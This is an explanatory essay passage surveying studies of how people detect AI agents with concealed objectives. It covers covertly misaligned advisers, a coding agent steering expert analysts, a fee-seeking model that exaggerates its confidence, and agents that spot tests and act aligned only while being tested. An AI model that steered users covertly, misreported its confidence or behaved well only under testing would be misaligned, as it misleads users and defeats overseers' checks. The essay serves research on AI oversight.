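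The effect was large in all versions of the paper, but its exact size is uncertain. The figures above come from the results section of the 2025 preprint. Its abstract gives different rates of switching to an inferior financial option, 62.3% with the plain misaligned adviser and 35.8% with the neutral one, which reduces the gap from 33 percentage points to 27. *PNAS* published a revised version in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. In that version, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight times.

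Some of the gap comes from losing a good adviser, since the neutral adviser moved many people to the best option. Every group had an adviser, so we can't tell how often people would have chosen badly by themselves. The gap is still the relevant figure for someone choosing between two AI systems, because choosing the misaligned one also means missing out on the other's help.

Giving the adviser psychological tactics barely changed how often people switched. Sabour and colleagues found that this adviser mostly chose pleasant tactics, and in the financial problems it used fabricated information in only 3.9% of its responses. A concealed objective was apparently enough by itself to get people to switch, at least over one conversation about options they didn't know well.

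Some participants mentioned signs that the adviser had an ulterior motive without being asked. In the financial problems, 13.2% of those with the plain misaligned adviser (5 of 38) and 28.9% of those with the adviser that used tactics (11 of 38) did so, compared with nobody who had the neutral adviser. With so few people, it is unclear whether the tactics made the adviser easier to detect. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10% of participants in any group mentioned such signs.

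Users can reasonably call a misaligned adviser helpful if it explained the options clearly or was pleasant to talk to. But in the emotional problems, users gave the neutral adviser and the plain misaligned one almost the same rating, so an operator who only asked whether they were satisfied would not learn that one adviser was steering people towards worse choices. Most people already expect an AI's choices to be closer to their own than they are, so they have little reason to look for a conflict.

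Participants lost nothing by choosing badly, and might have been more careful with their own money. In the emotional problems, some may also have disagreed with the researchers about which option was best. But the researchers had screened out people whose health conditions might make them vulnerable to distress, and some of those people may be easier to steer.

### Experts and an agent with an assigned preference

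Those participants were members of the public dealing with unfamiliar options. Experts working in their own field might be better at resisting an AI's preferences. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. All three researchers had positions at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the AI agent was Anthropic's Claude Code.

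The analysts had to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices they faced between defensible methods. These included whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs, how to compare farms, and whether the results should cover the whole cooperative or only the farms in the programme.

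For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its option honestly. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the study, it also had to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it about half the time by chance. The researchers' main measure removes these chance agreements by comparing opposite coin flips:

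effect = P( choose A | agent favours A ) − P( choose A | agent favours B )

The average effect was 72 percentage points, which is equivalent to 86% agreement. If the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts agreed with it by chance in half of the remaining 28%, they agreed with it in 86% of all choices.

Many analysts followed the agent even after stating a preference of their own. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against their stated preference, compared with 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

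The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but this had much less effect. According to Mediafax, 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme to all farms when the agent favoured that, compared with 36% when it didn't. With 50 people, a difference this size could be due to chance.

The agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. The analyst's choice of measure and method produced an estimate of the programme's benefit, and the recommendation depended largely on whether that estimate was high enough. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences on the four methods alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's opinion about the programme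 and still reach the conclusion that the agent's choice of methods had made likely.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those who answered the question felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

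The other 85% weren't necessarily hiding something. The researchers had asked them to justify their choices, and a good argument for measuring yield per hectare is still good if an AI thought of it. Some analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing, while others may have gone along with it and used its arguments because they were at hand. The study can't separate these groups. In both cases, a colleague who read the explanations couldn't have known that the analyst would probably have defended the opposite choice if a coin had landed differently.

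### Why this was deference but not necessarily error

Both options were defensible every time, so an analyst who always followed the agent could still have produced a sound analysis. This also means that reliance can't be measured here by counting how often analysts accepted wrong advice. The coin flips show that the agent determined many of the choices, but they don't show that any choice was bad.

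Following the agent may even have been reasonable given what the analysts knew. Suppose an analyst thinks that one of two methods suits the data slightly better, has no idea which, and believes that the agent picks the better one 80% of the time. When the agent recommends a method, she should raise her probability that it is the better one from 0.5 to 0.8. If she knew that a coin flip had decided the recommendation, she should leave it at 0.5, because the agent was equally likely to recommend the other method. She could still consider its arguments, but she would know that they made the case for only one side.

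The agent was also good at the job. Of the 50 analysts who used it, 3 made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who chose to work without it. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the agent doesn't account for the whole difference. But an analyst who has watched an agent write correct code for half an hour has a decent reason to follow its advice about methods.

The experiment covered only one task, and the researchers gave the agent strong preferences so that they could measure the effect. Agents in ordinary use may argue less firmly. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick points out, but that is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points.

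AI agents have preferences even when nobody assigns any. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had an AI agent analyse the same kind of survey data repeatedly. The agent reported effects for individuals every time it was asked to use the programming language R, but effects for the population when asked to use Python. Both are legitimate, but the choice apparently depended on which software libraries are popular in each language rather than on the research question. In another analysis, differences in method changed the main result by up to 100%.

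One analyst with an arbitrary preference does little harm, since others will have different ones. But if thousands of analysts use the same model, they may all pick up the same preference. A government that commissioned five separate evaluations of a farm programme might then get five similar answers and take the agreement as confirmation.

### An agent paid to sound confident

In both studies, the AI steered people by recommending options, but an agent can also steer them by misreporting how likely it is to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds.

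In their model, the user can do the task herself at a cost of e and be sure of success, or pay a smaller fee c to the agent, which may fail. Success is worth r to her. She should delegate if the probability of success is above

ρ* = 1 − (e − c)/r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving a database successfully is worth 100 to the shop owner, that doing it herself costs 40, and that the agent charges 10. She should then delegate if the agent has more than a 70% chance of succeeding. The agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and 60% of tasks are easy. Only the agent can tell which tasks are easy.

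If all agents are honest, they will express confidence only about the 60 easy tasks. She will delegate those and gain 20 points on each compared with doing it herself, for a total of 1,200. Now suppose that half of the agents always express confidence because they want the fee. She will hear confident reports about 20 hard tasks as well as the 60 easy ones, and the agents will succeed at 75% of these 80 tasks. That is still above her own 70%, so she should keep delegating, but she will gain only 5 points per task, or 400 in total. Although she is making the best decision she can, she loses two-thirds of the benefit because a confident report is now a less reliable sign that the agent will succeed.

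If only one agent in five is honest, the success rate after a confident report falls to 69%, and she should do everything herself. Honest agents then lose work too, including easy tasks they would have done well.

Arghal and colleagues prove that, in their two-round game, concern for reputation is not enough to keep every agent honest. If a user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would put a failure after a confident report down to bad luck, because even honest agents fail at 10% of easy tasks. An agent that wanted the fee would therefore lie, because it could do so without looking dishonest.

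When a person suspects that some agents lie, she trusts an agent less after it fails, so an agent that cares about future fees has a reason not to exaggerate. She learns how the agent performs only if she delegates to it, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by discouraging her from delegating. Under some conditions, an agent will even understate its confidence, because modesty makes it look honest. The less an agent cares about the future, the more it exaggerates, and below a certain level of concern, exaggerating is its only best strategy.

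The researchers then put a large language model in the agent's role and gave it the true probability of success for each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. On real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, the incentive also made its reports less accurate and less informative. In some situations it exaggerated less than the theory predicted, apparently because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate.

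The researchers calculated that this behaviour destroyed 68% of the gains from delegating. A user who understood exactly how the agent reported could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information needed to recover the rest. Warning people about a concealed objective would therefore help here, but it wouldn't restore what an honest agent would have told them. The players with the three unhelpful advisers had the same problem.

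The user in these experiments was a mathematical ideal who updated her beliefs perfectly, not a real person, so we don't know how people would respond to the same reports. The experiments also don't show how often deployed agents exaggerate, since the model was playing a game that rewarded it for being hired. But an operator that charges by the task has a similar incentive.

### A trusted adviser that changed nothing

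Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that people don't always follow an AI adviser they trust. Participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

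People who talked to the AI adviser found it much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than other people found the human adviser. The difference in trust was 0.92 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Yet people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences in the amounts given was statistically significant.

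This evidence that AI advice has no effect is weaker than it may appear. The reported statistics imply that, compared with no advice, talking to the AI could plausibly have reduced donations by about £10, a third of the average donation, or raised them by about £1. The evidence that AI and human advice had similar effects is somewhat stronger.

Greater trust in the AI was also unlikely to change donations much, because the AI had no assigned preference. Its instructions described the decision and told it to stay on topic. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so following either would have led to about the same donation.

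The AI may have had a preference that it dropped during the conversation. When the researchers asked it to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. With a real person, it adapted to what that person wanted. The researchers found that 87% of the AI advisers affirmed the participant's plans, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Participants also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. An adviser that mostly agrees with people can earn a lot of trust without changing any decisions.

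A lack of direction seems to best explain the difference from the earlier studies. Herdağdelen and colleagues might also have found no difference if they had only compared how often analysts chose each method with and without an agent, because the coin flips split the analysts about evenly between the two directions. They found a large effect because they knew which way each agent was pushing. The donation experiment can't rule out that the AI led some people to give more and others less. But large shifts in both directions are unlikely, since participants' initial plans predicted their final donations very well.

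Those initial plans suggest another explanation: people may already know how much they want to give to charity, so they need an adviser less than when choosing a statistical method. The results of Sabour and colleagues partly fit this, since participants kept the best option more often in emotional problems (29.9%) than in financial ones (12.6%). But a plan isn't enough protection by itself. Participants in that study had also rated their options before meeting the adviser, and most analysts who had stated a preference gave it up when the agent disagreed.

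Real money may also have made people more careful, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues, cited by Maier and colleagues, advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest even though money was at stake. It made no difference whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Unlike ChatGPT's advice, this advice pushed everyone in the same direction.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports another donation experiment, this time with a chatbot that represented a charity and so had a stake in the decision. Each additional point of trust in the chatbot was associated with €0.97 more in donations. Trusting people may be more generous, so this doesn't prove that trust increased donations. But it is what we would expect if trust matters mainly when the adviser has a stake in the decision.

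The obvious next experiment would randomly assign the donation adviser a preference for high or low amounts. If people still donated the same amount, their prior preferences or the real stakes would become the better explanation.

### From advice to watched behaviour

All of these studies involved advisers or agents that reported to a user, so their results may not apply to people who just watch an AI act. An agent that acts for itself has to choose between outcomes, and someone who can see those outcomes may notice that it keeps choosing ones she wouldn't want, whereas an adviser gives up nothing by recommending a bad option. Participants in the gem experiments could notice such choices, but those who talked to the misaligned shopping advisers saw only arguments.

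A person overseeing an agent can also miss more than a person taking its advice. The analysts knew there were two ways to measure productivity because they chose between them. An agent doing the whole analysis alone might make that choice in one line of code, as the agent in Nesta's tests did with its individual and population effects. An overseer would see the finished estimate and might never learn there was an alternative. The 86% figure could therefore understate how much an agent decides when it works unsupervised.

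The lottery players were probably closest to people watching an agent, because the coloured card contained no arguments and they could compare it with the result each time. They coped reasonably well, but they had a warning and nearly 200 results to learn from. No experiment seems to have tested people who watch an AI with a concealed objective, get no warning and see only a few outcomes, as the shop owner does with her two agents.

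## Choosing situations that reveal an agent's objective

The shop owner could learn more about her two agents by choosing the situations in which she watches them. For example, she could give each of them a copy of her database and a task on which an agent that shares her objective would act differently from one that doesn't. If both kinds of agent would do the same thing, she would learn nothing about their objectives by watching.

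The likelihood ratio expresses how much an action tells her:

likelihood ratio = P( action | aligned ) / P( action | misaligned )

She multiplies her odds that the agent is aligned by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them where they were.

In the gem game, where A is worth 10 points and C is worth 1 to an aligned agent, and the reverse to a misaligned one, the ratio depends on what a level contains:

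| What the agent can take | Aligned agent takes the first option | Misaligned agent takes the first option | Likelihood ratio if the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem A only | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Gem A, or gem C | 88% | 12% | 7.4 |
| Gem A, or a gem worth 5 points to both agents | 75% | 29% | 2.6 |
| A gem worth 10 points to both agents, or one worth 1 point to both | 88% | 88% | 1 |

The watcher learns nothing from the level with a single gem because every agent has to take it. An agent can get the level in the bottom row wrong, but that level is just as useless for telling the two kinds of agent apart because both want the same gem.

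The shop owner needs at least a rough list of objectives an agent might have to find a useful task. Suppose she suspects one agent cares only about finishing. She could arrange for the new backup to fail its check an hour before the deadline and see whether the agent waits or deletes the old database anyway. This wouldn't expose an agent that works for the storage firm, because that agent would have no objection to waiting. She would need a different test for it, such as asking for the cheapest storage when a rival firm charges less.

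### Why a long clean record can be weak evidence

Much of an agent's everyday work resembles the bottom row of the table. Suppose an aligned agent sends order confirmations correctly 99.9% of the time, and a misaligned one 99.8%, because it rarely gains anything by sending them incorrectly. Each correct confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.001. A thousand in a row multiply the odds of alignment by 2.7, and two thousand multiply them by 7.4, the same as a single choice of A over C in the gem game.

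The record is still good evidence that the agent can send confirmations. It may also include a few situations where a misaligned agent would have acted differently, but the shop owner can't tell whether it does from the number of successes.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) make a similar point in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. A passenger who hears that a self-driving car has covered more than a million miles without causing an accident still doesn't know which situations the car cannot handle. On an empty motorway, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up or slows down a little, so she can learn little from those miles about how it will react when the vehicle in front brakes hard.

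### Showing people the moments that matter

Huang and colleagues propose showing people an agent's critical states, the situations where it matters a great deal what the agent does. One of their definitions counts situation s as critical if

max_a Q(s, a) − average_a Q(s, a) > t

Q(s, a) is again the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a, and t is a threshold that someone must choose. The left side is the average reward the agent would lose by acting at random instead of taking the action it rates best. For the aligned agent in the gem game, this loss is 4.5 points when it chooses between A and C, and zero when there is only one gem.

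A critical state may not reveal an agent's objective. If one box holds a gem worth 10 points to both kinds of agent and the other box is empty, either agent would lose 5 points on average by choosing at random. By this measure the choice is more critical than the one between A and C, but its likelihood ratio is 1 because both agents would take the gem. The list of critical states can reveal more than any one of them, because it comes from the agent's own Q-values. If red lights aren't on a car's list, the car hasn't learned that stopping at them matters, and a passenger can find this out before getting in.

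In the first of two studies, 72 people judged programs that played the video game Pong. Some learned only that a program won 95% of its games, while others saw a set of its critical states. Participants trusted a program much less if it did the wrong thing in one of these states. But when the set left out an important state or included an unimportant one, their trust didn't fall significantly. People apparently notice a bad action more readily than an omission from the set, which is a problem if the agent's objective leaves out something they care about.

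The second study had 60 participants and two programs that steered a car along a simulated highway. The program that had trained longer crashed once every 700 steps on average, and the other crashed almost as rarely, once every 640 steps. But the worse driver failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had mastered. Participants saw each program in its ten most distinctive critical states, in randomly selected situations, or in a one-minute recording. Then they rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse driver than from the better one. They also tended to trust the better driver more, but that difference could be due to chance.

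Seeing critical states made people less inclined to take over from either driver, so it increased reliance on the worse driver too, though by less. Both drivers had trained on the same reward function, so participants were looking for the less competent agent rather than a misaligned one. Listing an agent's critical states also requires access to its Q-values or action probabilities, which the shop owner is unlikely to get from a company that sells her an agent.

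### Demonstrations that differ from what people expect

A viewer can learn nothing from even a critical situation if she has already guessed what the agent will do. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose demonstrations by modelling what the viewer expects.

Their example is a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each step and 3 points for driving through mud. The viewer knows that steps and mud might matter to the robot, but not how much. Each demonstration gives her a constraint:

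w · ( μ_robot − μ_alternative ) ≥ 0

μ lists how much mud and how many steps a path has, and w lists what the robot gains or loses for each. The formula means that, by the robot's own values, the path it took must be at least as good as the path it didn't take.

In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid some mud, so its penalty for mud must be at least as large as its penalty for two steps. In the next one, a detour would take four extra steps, and the robot drives through the mud instead. The viewer now knows that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4 points, and would learn nothing from another two-step detour. The principle is the same as in the gem game, but because this robot never makes mistakes, the viewer can completely rule out any objective that doesn't fit its path, instead of just considering that objective less likely.

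The value of a demonstration also depends on which alternative the viewer has in mind. Someone who has just watched the robot avoid mud will probably expect it to do so again and be surprised if it drives through. An older selection method compared the robot's path with paths that differed by a single move. Some of those paths made no sense, such as one that first avoided the mud and later drove into it.

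Lee and colleagues tested their method on 216 people, who watched demonstrations in three simple games and then predicted the robot's path in new layouts. Overall, the method did no better than the older one. On the hardest layouts, participants who had seen the more surprising demonstrations got 44% of the paths right, compared with 37% for the others. On the easiest layouts they did worse, at 83% compared with 90%, and they reported more mental effort. The researchers suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected. An overseer might accept worse predictions in easy cases if mistakes in hard cases do more harm, but she would still mispredict more than half of the hard cases.

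The study was more successful at predicting which layouts people would find hard. A layout counted as easier when more of the objectives a viewer might plausibly have in mind would lead her to the right path. Participants got 86% of the paths right on layouts rated easy, 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones. They were also less confident on the harder layouts, so they had some sense of their own limits.

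*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) then added tests during the teaching. After a few demonstrations, the participant predicts what the robot will do. If she is wrong, the system shows her the right answer, revises its estimate of what she believes and picks another demonstration to correct the misunderstanding. This reduced regret, the reward lost through participants' wrong predictions, by 43% compared with a baseline. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a 2026 thesis, continues this work with two more classroom techniques: participants see demonstrations of the robot behaving badly, and they explain what they believe about its policy.

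These methods assume that viewers infer a robot's objective instead of copying what it did in similar places. Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf (2024), in *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations*, tested this with 17 people, who watched five routes across a strange planet and then steered a robot over new terrain. A model that infers rewards generally fitted their routes better than one that imitates actions. The imitation model fitted only 19 of 224 routes better, and 16 of those came from levels with more than seven kinds of terrain feature, so people may copy when there is too much to infer. However, an earlier study with similar tasks found more imitation, and participants in this one had little reason to copy because copying worked badly on the new terrain.

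Lee and colleagues' participants had two kinds of help that the shop owner lacks. In the 2022 study, they knew which features could affect the robot's reward and only had to estimate how much, while the shop owner might never think of storage fees as a feature. The system also chose demonstrations to reveal the robot's objective, which an operator that has concealed an objective is unlikely to do.

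### A short test for alignment

An overseer who chooses the test herself doesn't need the operator's cooperation in selecting it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for something like a driving test, a short set of questions that could check any agent against one person's values. They call an agent aligned, within a tolerance of ε, if

V*(s) − V^agent(s) ≤ ε, for every situation s

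V* is the most value, by her own standards, that the person could get from situation s onwards, and V^agent is the value she would get if the agent acted. An agent can pass even if its reward function differs from hers. For example, an agent that values A at 100 points and C at 2 will still always take A.

In the gem game, if agents never made mistakes, it would be enough to ask whether the agent values A strictly more than C, since an agent that cares about neither gem might take A one day and C the next. Brown and colleagues give a slightly larger example, in which a robot on an island is meant to reach a green square, with a small penalty for crossing white squares and a large one for entering the water. Here it is enough to ask whether the robot prefers reaching the green square to visiting more white squares, and whether it prefers white squares to water. If the answer to both is yes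 and the robot always does what is best by its own reward function, it will act correctly from every square.

Checking whether an agent has a particular objective is easier than finding out which objective it has. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to check a rational agent across an infinite family of environments with the same possible situations and the same reward function. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the agent would do in it.

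If the tester can only watch the agent's actions, she can never be certain, because the agent might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. She can still try to pick informative situations. Brown and colleagues turned Huang and colleagues' critical states into a test of this kind, and found that many of its questions were redundant because different situations are often critical for the same reason.

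Most people can't write down their own reward function, so the researchers also built tests from preferences. In a driving simulation, a simulated person compared pairs of routes, and a program condensed the 100 answers into a test. One six-question test sorted every agent correctly. A test made from real people's answers was 72% accurate in a small pilot. Real people may answer inconsistently or care about something missing from the program's list of features.

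The island robot's answers reliably reflected its reward function. But if the shop owner asks a language model whether it would rather miss a deadline or lose data, it may give the right answer and then do the opposite. She would do better to set up the situation in her copy of the database and watch what the model does, even though this gives her less certainty than the theorem guarantees.

### Agents that make their goals obvious

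Developers can also build agents whose ordinary behaviour makes their goals easier to infer. Suppose an agent's goal is ahead and to its left, and another possible goal is ahead and to its right. The agent can go straight ahead first and turn left later without travelling farther than if it turned left at once. But an observer then can't tell which goal it is heading for until it turns, whereas turning left at once would let them guess from the first move.

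Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, trained agents to choose moves that better reveal their goals. During training, the agents earned extra reward when a model of a human observer would infer their actual goal. Then 300 people watched four to eight moves by different agents and guessed which of two goals each was heading for, earning three cents for every correct answer. They were right only about 55% to 60% of the time for agents without this training, barely better than chance, and much more often for agents with it.

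Agents' objectives were easiest to infer when the agents used a realistic model of the observer. Yu and colleagues recorded people playing the game themselves, and a neural network trained on human play predicted 79% of their moves. The assumption that people expect an agent to take the shortest path, which many theories make, predicted only 45%. Observers could more easily infer the objectives of agents that used the network to anticipate how they would be interpreted than those of agents that assumed observers expect shortest paths.

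In another experiment, 400 people each played alongside one of five agents and earned points when both players reached matching goals. They scored highest with the agent that took their beliefs about its intention into account. Both players wanted the same outcome, so the agent gained from letting its partner understand it. A misaligned agent might gain more from being misunderstood, and a developer could presumably use the same model of the observer to reward it for moves that make an observer infer the wrong goal. Behaviour that seems to make an agent's goal clear is therefore not enough to show that the agent is honest.

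### How observers misread what they see

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an agent that isn't trying to mislead them. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people while they watched a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The researchers recorded an inference that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function included nothing about safety.

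On a lake with holes, an agent that only wants to reach the exit will learn to avoid the holes, because falling into one would stop it from getting there. It will behave much like an agent that also dislikes danger, so an observer can easily mistake one for the other. The observer could tell them apart with a risky shortcut that is worth taking for an agent that only wants to arrive soon, but not for the other.

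Asking what was going on in the agent's "brain" and showing a human-looking figure on the screen may have encouraged people to describe the agent in human terms. The researchers removed both features in a follow-up with 34 participants and 816 written answers, and had participants read a description of the robot's rewards before they watched. Some still thought the robot cared about safety, for example that a robot pushing a box of medicine wanted to "safely place it across the table for the patient". The robot's reward depended on distance and delivery, but its training scenario did involve a patient, which may have suggested the idea.

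Misunderstanding the environment can also distort people's judgements. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) had 211 people help an elf named Elfie plan a walk to a cookie without falling into any holes. Half read that the ground was stable, and the others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw Elfie carry out a plan.

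Participants who thought the ground was slippery favoured routes that kept further from the edges, whether they were choosing between two plans, dragging a planned path into a new position, or placing obstacles to make Elfie stop and plan again. Across the three tasks, the instructions shifted their feedback by roughly one standard deviation, a large effect. Participants' ratings of how likely Elfie was to slip accounted for between a third and a little over half of the shift. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single rating didn't capture, or participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

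An AI system trained on this feedback could infer that people like long walks, when they actually want the cookie and have heard that the ground is dangerous. Switching to another kind of feedback wouldn't help, because all three kinds shifted in the same way.

Although the study measured feedback rather than judgements about Elfie's objective, the same confusion could affect how an overseer judges an agent. Someone who wrongly believes the ground is slippery may think an agent that walks along the edge is reckless. If the shop owner doesn't know that her hosting company keeps nightly backups, an agent that deletes the old database may seem not to care about her data. If the agent knows about the backups, the deletion may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Watching what happens next could correct her mistake, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the agent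 take the action that would prove her wrong.

### When an agent recognises the test

All of these methods assume that an agent acts the same way when tested or observed as it does when nobody is checking. A language model may notice signs of a test, for instance if the shop owner has replaced her customers' names with obviously invented ones. A misaligned agent could then act as an aligned one would during the test.

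Suppose a misaligned agent in the gem game recognises half of the tests and takes A in those as often as an aligned agent would. It will then take A 50% of the time overall, so each choice of A multiplies the odds of alignment by only 1.8 instead of 7.4. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, each choice of A multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and the watcher learns almost nothing even from a well-chosen test.

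## Measuring whether people follow the right agent

Suppose a consumer group publishes a guide to testing AI agents and wants to know whether it helps people like the shop owner. The group could ask readers how much they trust their agents or count how often they follow them, but either number could rise while readers' choices got worse.

In an invented example, two groups of people each decide in 100 cases whether to follow an agent. The agent is aligned with the person deciding in 50 cases and misaligned in the other 50. Following an aligned agent earns 10 points, following a misaligned one loses 10, and refusing earns nothing.

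| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned agents followed | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Misaligned agents followed | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Overall follow rate | 85% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Points earned | 50 | 250 |

Group X relies on agents almost twice as much as Group Y, but it follows misaligned agents nearly as readily as aligned ones. Discrimination is the gap between those two rates:

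discrimination = P( follow | aligned ) − P( follow | misaligned )

The measure is 1 for someone who follows all the aligned agents and none of the misaligned ones, and 0 for someone who follows every agent, no agent or a random selection.

But better discrimination doesn't guarantee higher earnings. If 90 of the 100 agents were aligned and both groups kept the same follow rates, X would earn 730 points and Y only 610, because Y would turn down 27 good agents to avoid 8 bad ones. Following every agent would earn 800. The two groups would earn the same if three-quarters of the agents were aligned. So to judge a group's choices, we need both follow rates, the share of agents that are aligned, and the stakes.

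### What trust scores and follow rates leave out

Trust and reliance can change separately. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites earlier research in which reliance rose as tasks became more complex and uncertain, but trust stayed the same. In another study it cites, radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much.

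Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether people follow the right agent. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people enjoyed searching for products more with a language model, even when their decisions were less accurate. The paper also distinguishes doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, since a person may doubt an answer and still use it. Nearly all the studies it reviews measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking.

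An operator that used its records of what users accepted instead of questionnaires would find rates of 85% for X and 45% for Y, but not which agents were aligned. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem in simulations. Three methods for detecting bias in a simulated decision-maker from its actions alone were right half the time, no better than guessing, whether the record held 25 actions or 800. An observer who also saw the payoffs could learn whether the decision-maker was biased. Similarly, the experiment with charts of an AI's values showed that people relied on the AI less, but not that they chose better.

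Two groups can follow agents at different rates and still have the same discrimination and even the same earnings. If one group follows 45 aligned and 25 misaligned agents, and another follows 25 and 5, both have a discrimination of 0.4 and earn 200 points. If the penalty for following a misaligned agent then rises from 10 points to 30, the first group has a net loss of 300 points, while the second still earns 100.

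Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied 290 people, some using an AI that made recommendations and others using one designed around weighing hypotheses. They used signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case separately from how much evidence they want before acting. Both groups performed equally well, but those who got recommendations needed less evidence before acting and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to this bias as novices.

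### Following too often, or following the wrong ones

Research on AI advice measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is correct and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses both measures in a study of advice from several AIs at once. If we count aligned agents as correct, group X scores 0.9 and 0.2, and group Y scores 0.7 and 0.8. Each group's discrimination is the sum of its two scores minus 1.

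Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, leads to contradictions. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right about 80 of them. The person accepts 15 of its 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of its 80 right ones, making 23 errors. She would have made only 20 if she had always followed the AI, so she apparently relied on it too little. Yet most of her errors came from accepting wrong answers, which is relying on it too much under the usual definition.

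The framework avoids this by measuring errors in lost payoff. It treats each decision as a choice between two recommendations, the AI's and the one the person made before seeing it. Reliance is how often she picks the AI's when the two differ. Guo and colleagues then compare her earnings, B, with three other amounts:

- R_∅, the rational baseline, is what she would earn by always following whichever of the two is better on average.
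- R, the rational benchmark, is what an ideal reasoner would earn by using all the information in each case.
- R^m is what that ideal reasoner would earn if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as she did.

Her total loss then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − R^m) / (R − R_∅)

discrimination loss = (R^m − B) / (R − R_∅)

In the example of X and Y, refusing takes the place of the person's own recommendation. Always following and always refusing both earn 0, so the baseline is 0. If an ideal reasoner could read every agent's objective perfectly, the benchmark would be 500.

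| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agents followed | 85 | 45 |
| Most it could earn by following that many | 150 | 450 |
| Points earned | 50 | 250 |
| Reliance loss | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.2 | 0.4 |

X has a smaller discrimination loss than Y, even though X is worse at telling agents apart. X follows 85 of 100 agents, so it rejects too few to lose much by rejecting the wrong ones. At that follow rate, perfect choices would earn 150 points more than random ones, and X earned a third of that difference. At Y's follow rate, the difference is 450 points, and Y earned more than half of it.

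The reliance loss doesn't by itself show that X should mainly follow fewer agents, because the calculation assumes that X would drop the right ones. If X dropped a random half of the agents it follows now, its earnings would fall from 50 points to 25.

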